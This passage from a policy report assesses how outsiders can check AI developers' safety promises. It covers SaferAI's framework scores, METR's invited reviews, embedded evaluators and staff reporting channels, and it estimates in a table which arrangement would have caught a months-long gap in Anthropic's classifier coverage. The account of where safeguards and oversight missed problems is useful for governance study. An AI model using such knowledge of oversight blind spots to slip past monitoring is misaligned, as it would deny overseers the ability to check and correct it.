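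### Grading what companies promise

Outsiders can at least compare what developers promise. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues from the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they gave quotes from the framework, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement, so a reader who disagrees with a score can see where it came from.

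Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent and Cohere lowest with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", which is the score of an imaginary company that did as well on every criterion as the best of the twelve:

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
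| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The ceiling helps answer companies that call stronger promises impractical, because at least one competitor has already made each of those promises. The gap is largest in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The researchers suggest that companies can copy governance practices from other industries, while the science of measuring AI risk is still new.

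Stelling and colleagues found that independent oversight was largely absent. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was also zero. Most frameworks qualified major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who had the final decision. Outsiders can do little to verify such a promise, because almost any conduct would be consistent with it. The researchers conclude that the frameworks currently work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

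The researchers concede that the scores involve subjective judgement and record whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. The benchmark also comes largely from an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, is one of the graders. Most importantly, the study covers what companies wrote, not what they did. When Anthropic received the highest score, its classifiers had been missing from its human-feedback platforms for about seven months.

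### Access by invitation

Outsiders need access to companies to check what they do, and so far they have mostly gained it by invitation. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best-known example. METR was independent enough to question Anthropic's view of the automated-research threshold in November. But its review of the February report covered only automated research, so METR had no reason to ask where the biological classifiers were running.

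An outside review can also help before the reviewer has read anything, because it gives the company a good reason to check its own files first. Anthropic found its fourth break-in while preparing transcripts for METR's investigation of the first three.

Third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies would have more continuous access. On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed this arrangement and committed Anthropic to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

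Embedded evaluators are the closest AI companies have come to resident inspectors, but an NRC inspector works for the government, has a legal right of access, and can start a process that ends in a penalty, while an embedded evaluator has whatever access the company grants. To find and report a gap in a safeguard, evaluators would need the raw counts of requests served, each safeguard's settings, and the right to publish their findings without the company's approval. The inspector at Millstone saw that the plant was declining but could not get anyone to act, so it also matters who receives an evaluator's report and what they must do with it.

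A company's own staff can see more than any of these outsiders. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff a process for anonymously reporting possible noncompliance to the officer responsible for the policy. It also promised protection from retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about that officer. SB 53 now requires large developers to have an anonymous internal channel for certain safety concerns, and it protects employees who manage the most serious risks if they go to the authorities.

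A reporting channel costs little and is available at any hour, but someone has to realise there is something to report. An anonymous channel would not have helped the OpenAI team that saw a warning sign in May 2026 if the team didn't understand why the sign mattered.

### Who could have found the two lapses

The eleven-month classifier gap and the missing risk tiers are good tests of these arrangements because the gap was hidden inside a company, while anyone who read OpenAI's safety reports could see that the tiers were missing. The times below are estimates.

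| Arrangement | Classifier gap | Missing risk tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator | Within days, with raw counts of requests | Before release, with access to the assessment |
| Staff channel | At any time, if someone understood the flag | Before release |
| Annual audit | About six months, if the auditor tested the feedback platforms | Up to a year |
| Public release reports under SB 53 | Not at all | On the day of release |
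| Model reports to the EU's AI Office | Probably not | Around release |
| Incident reports under SB 53 | Not at all | Not at all |
| METR's review of the February report | Not at all | Not applicable |

An annual audit on a date unrelated to the classifier gap would have had an 11 in 12 chance (92 percent) of taking place while the gap was open. If audits took place every three years, as they do for reactor operators' commitments, the chance would have been 31 percent. The chance of finding the gap would have been lower in both cases, because an auditor who worked from Anthropic's own list of routes would have missed the feedback platforms.

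A reporting rule like the NRC's would have required Anthropic to disclose the gap sooner, though it would not have helped anyone find it. Anthropic closed the gap in April 2026 and disclosed it on 14 August. If the company discovered the gap by the end of April, a 60-day deadline would have expired by 29 June, more than six weeks earlier. Other developers could have used those weeks to check their own platforms.

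An embedded evaluator seems best suited to catching the classifier gap, because a daily count would have exposed it quickly. Anthropic's own staff could have done the count, but an outsider is more likely to insist on it because outsiders have less reason to assume that a safeguard works everywhere it should.

Anyone could see without inside access that the risk tiers were missing, but the Midas Project's accusation appeared only in September. A state official could have found the omission in June, on the day of the first release without them, by checking the safety report for every assessment that the framework describes. To find out whether OpenAI had assigned the tiers without publishing them, the official would have had to send a written question, which the company was legally obliged to answer.
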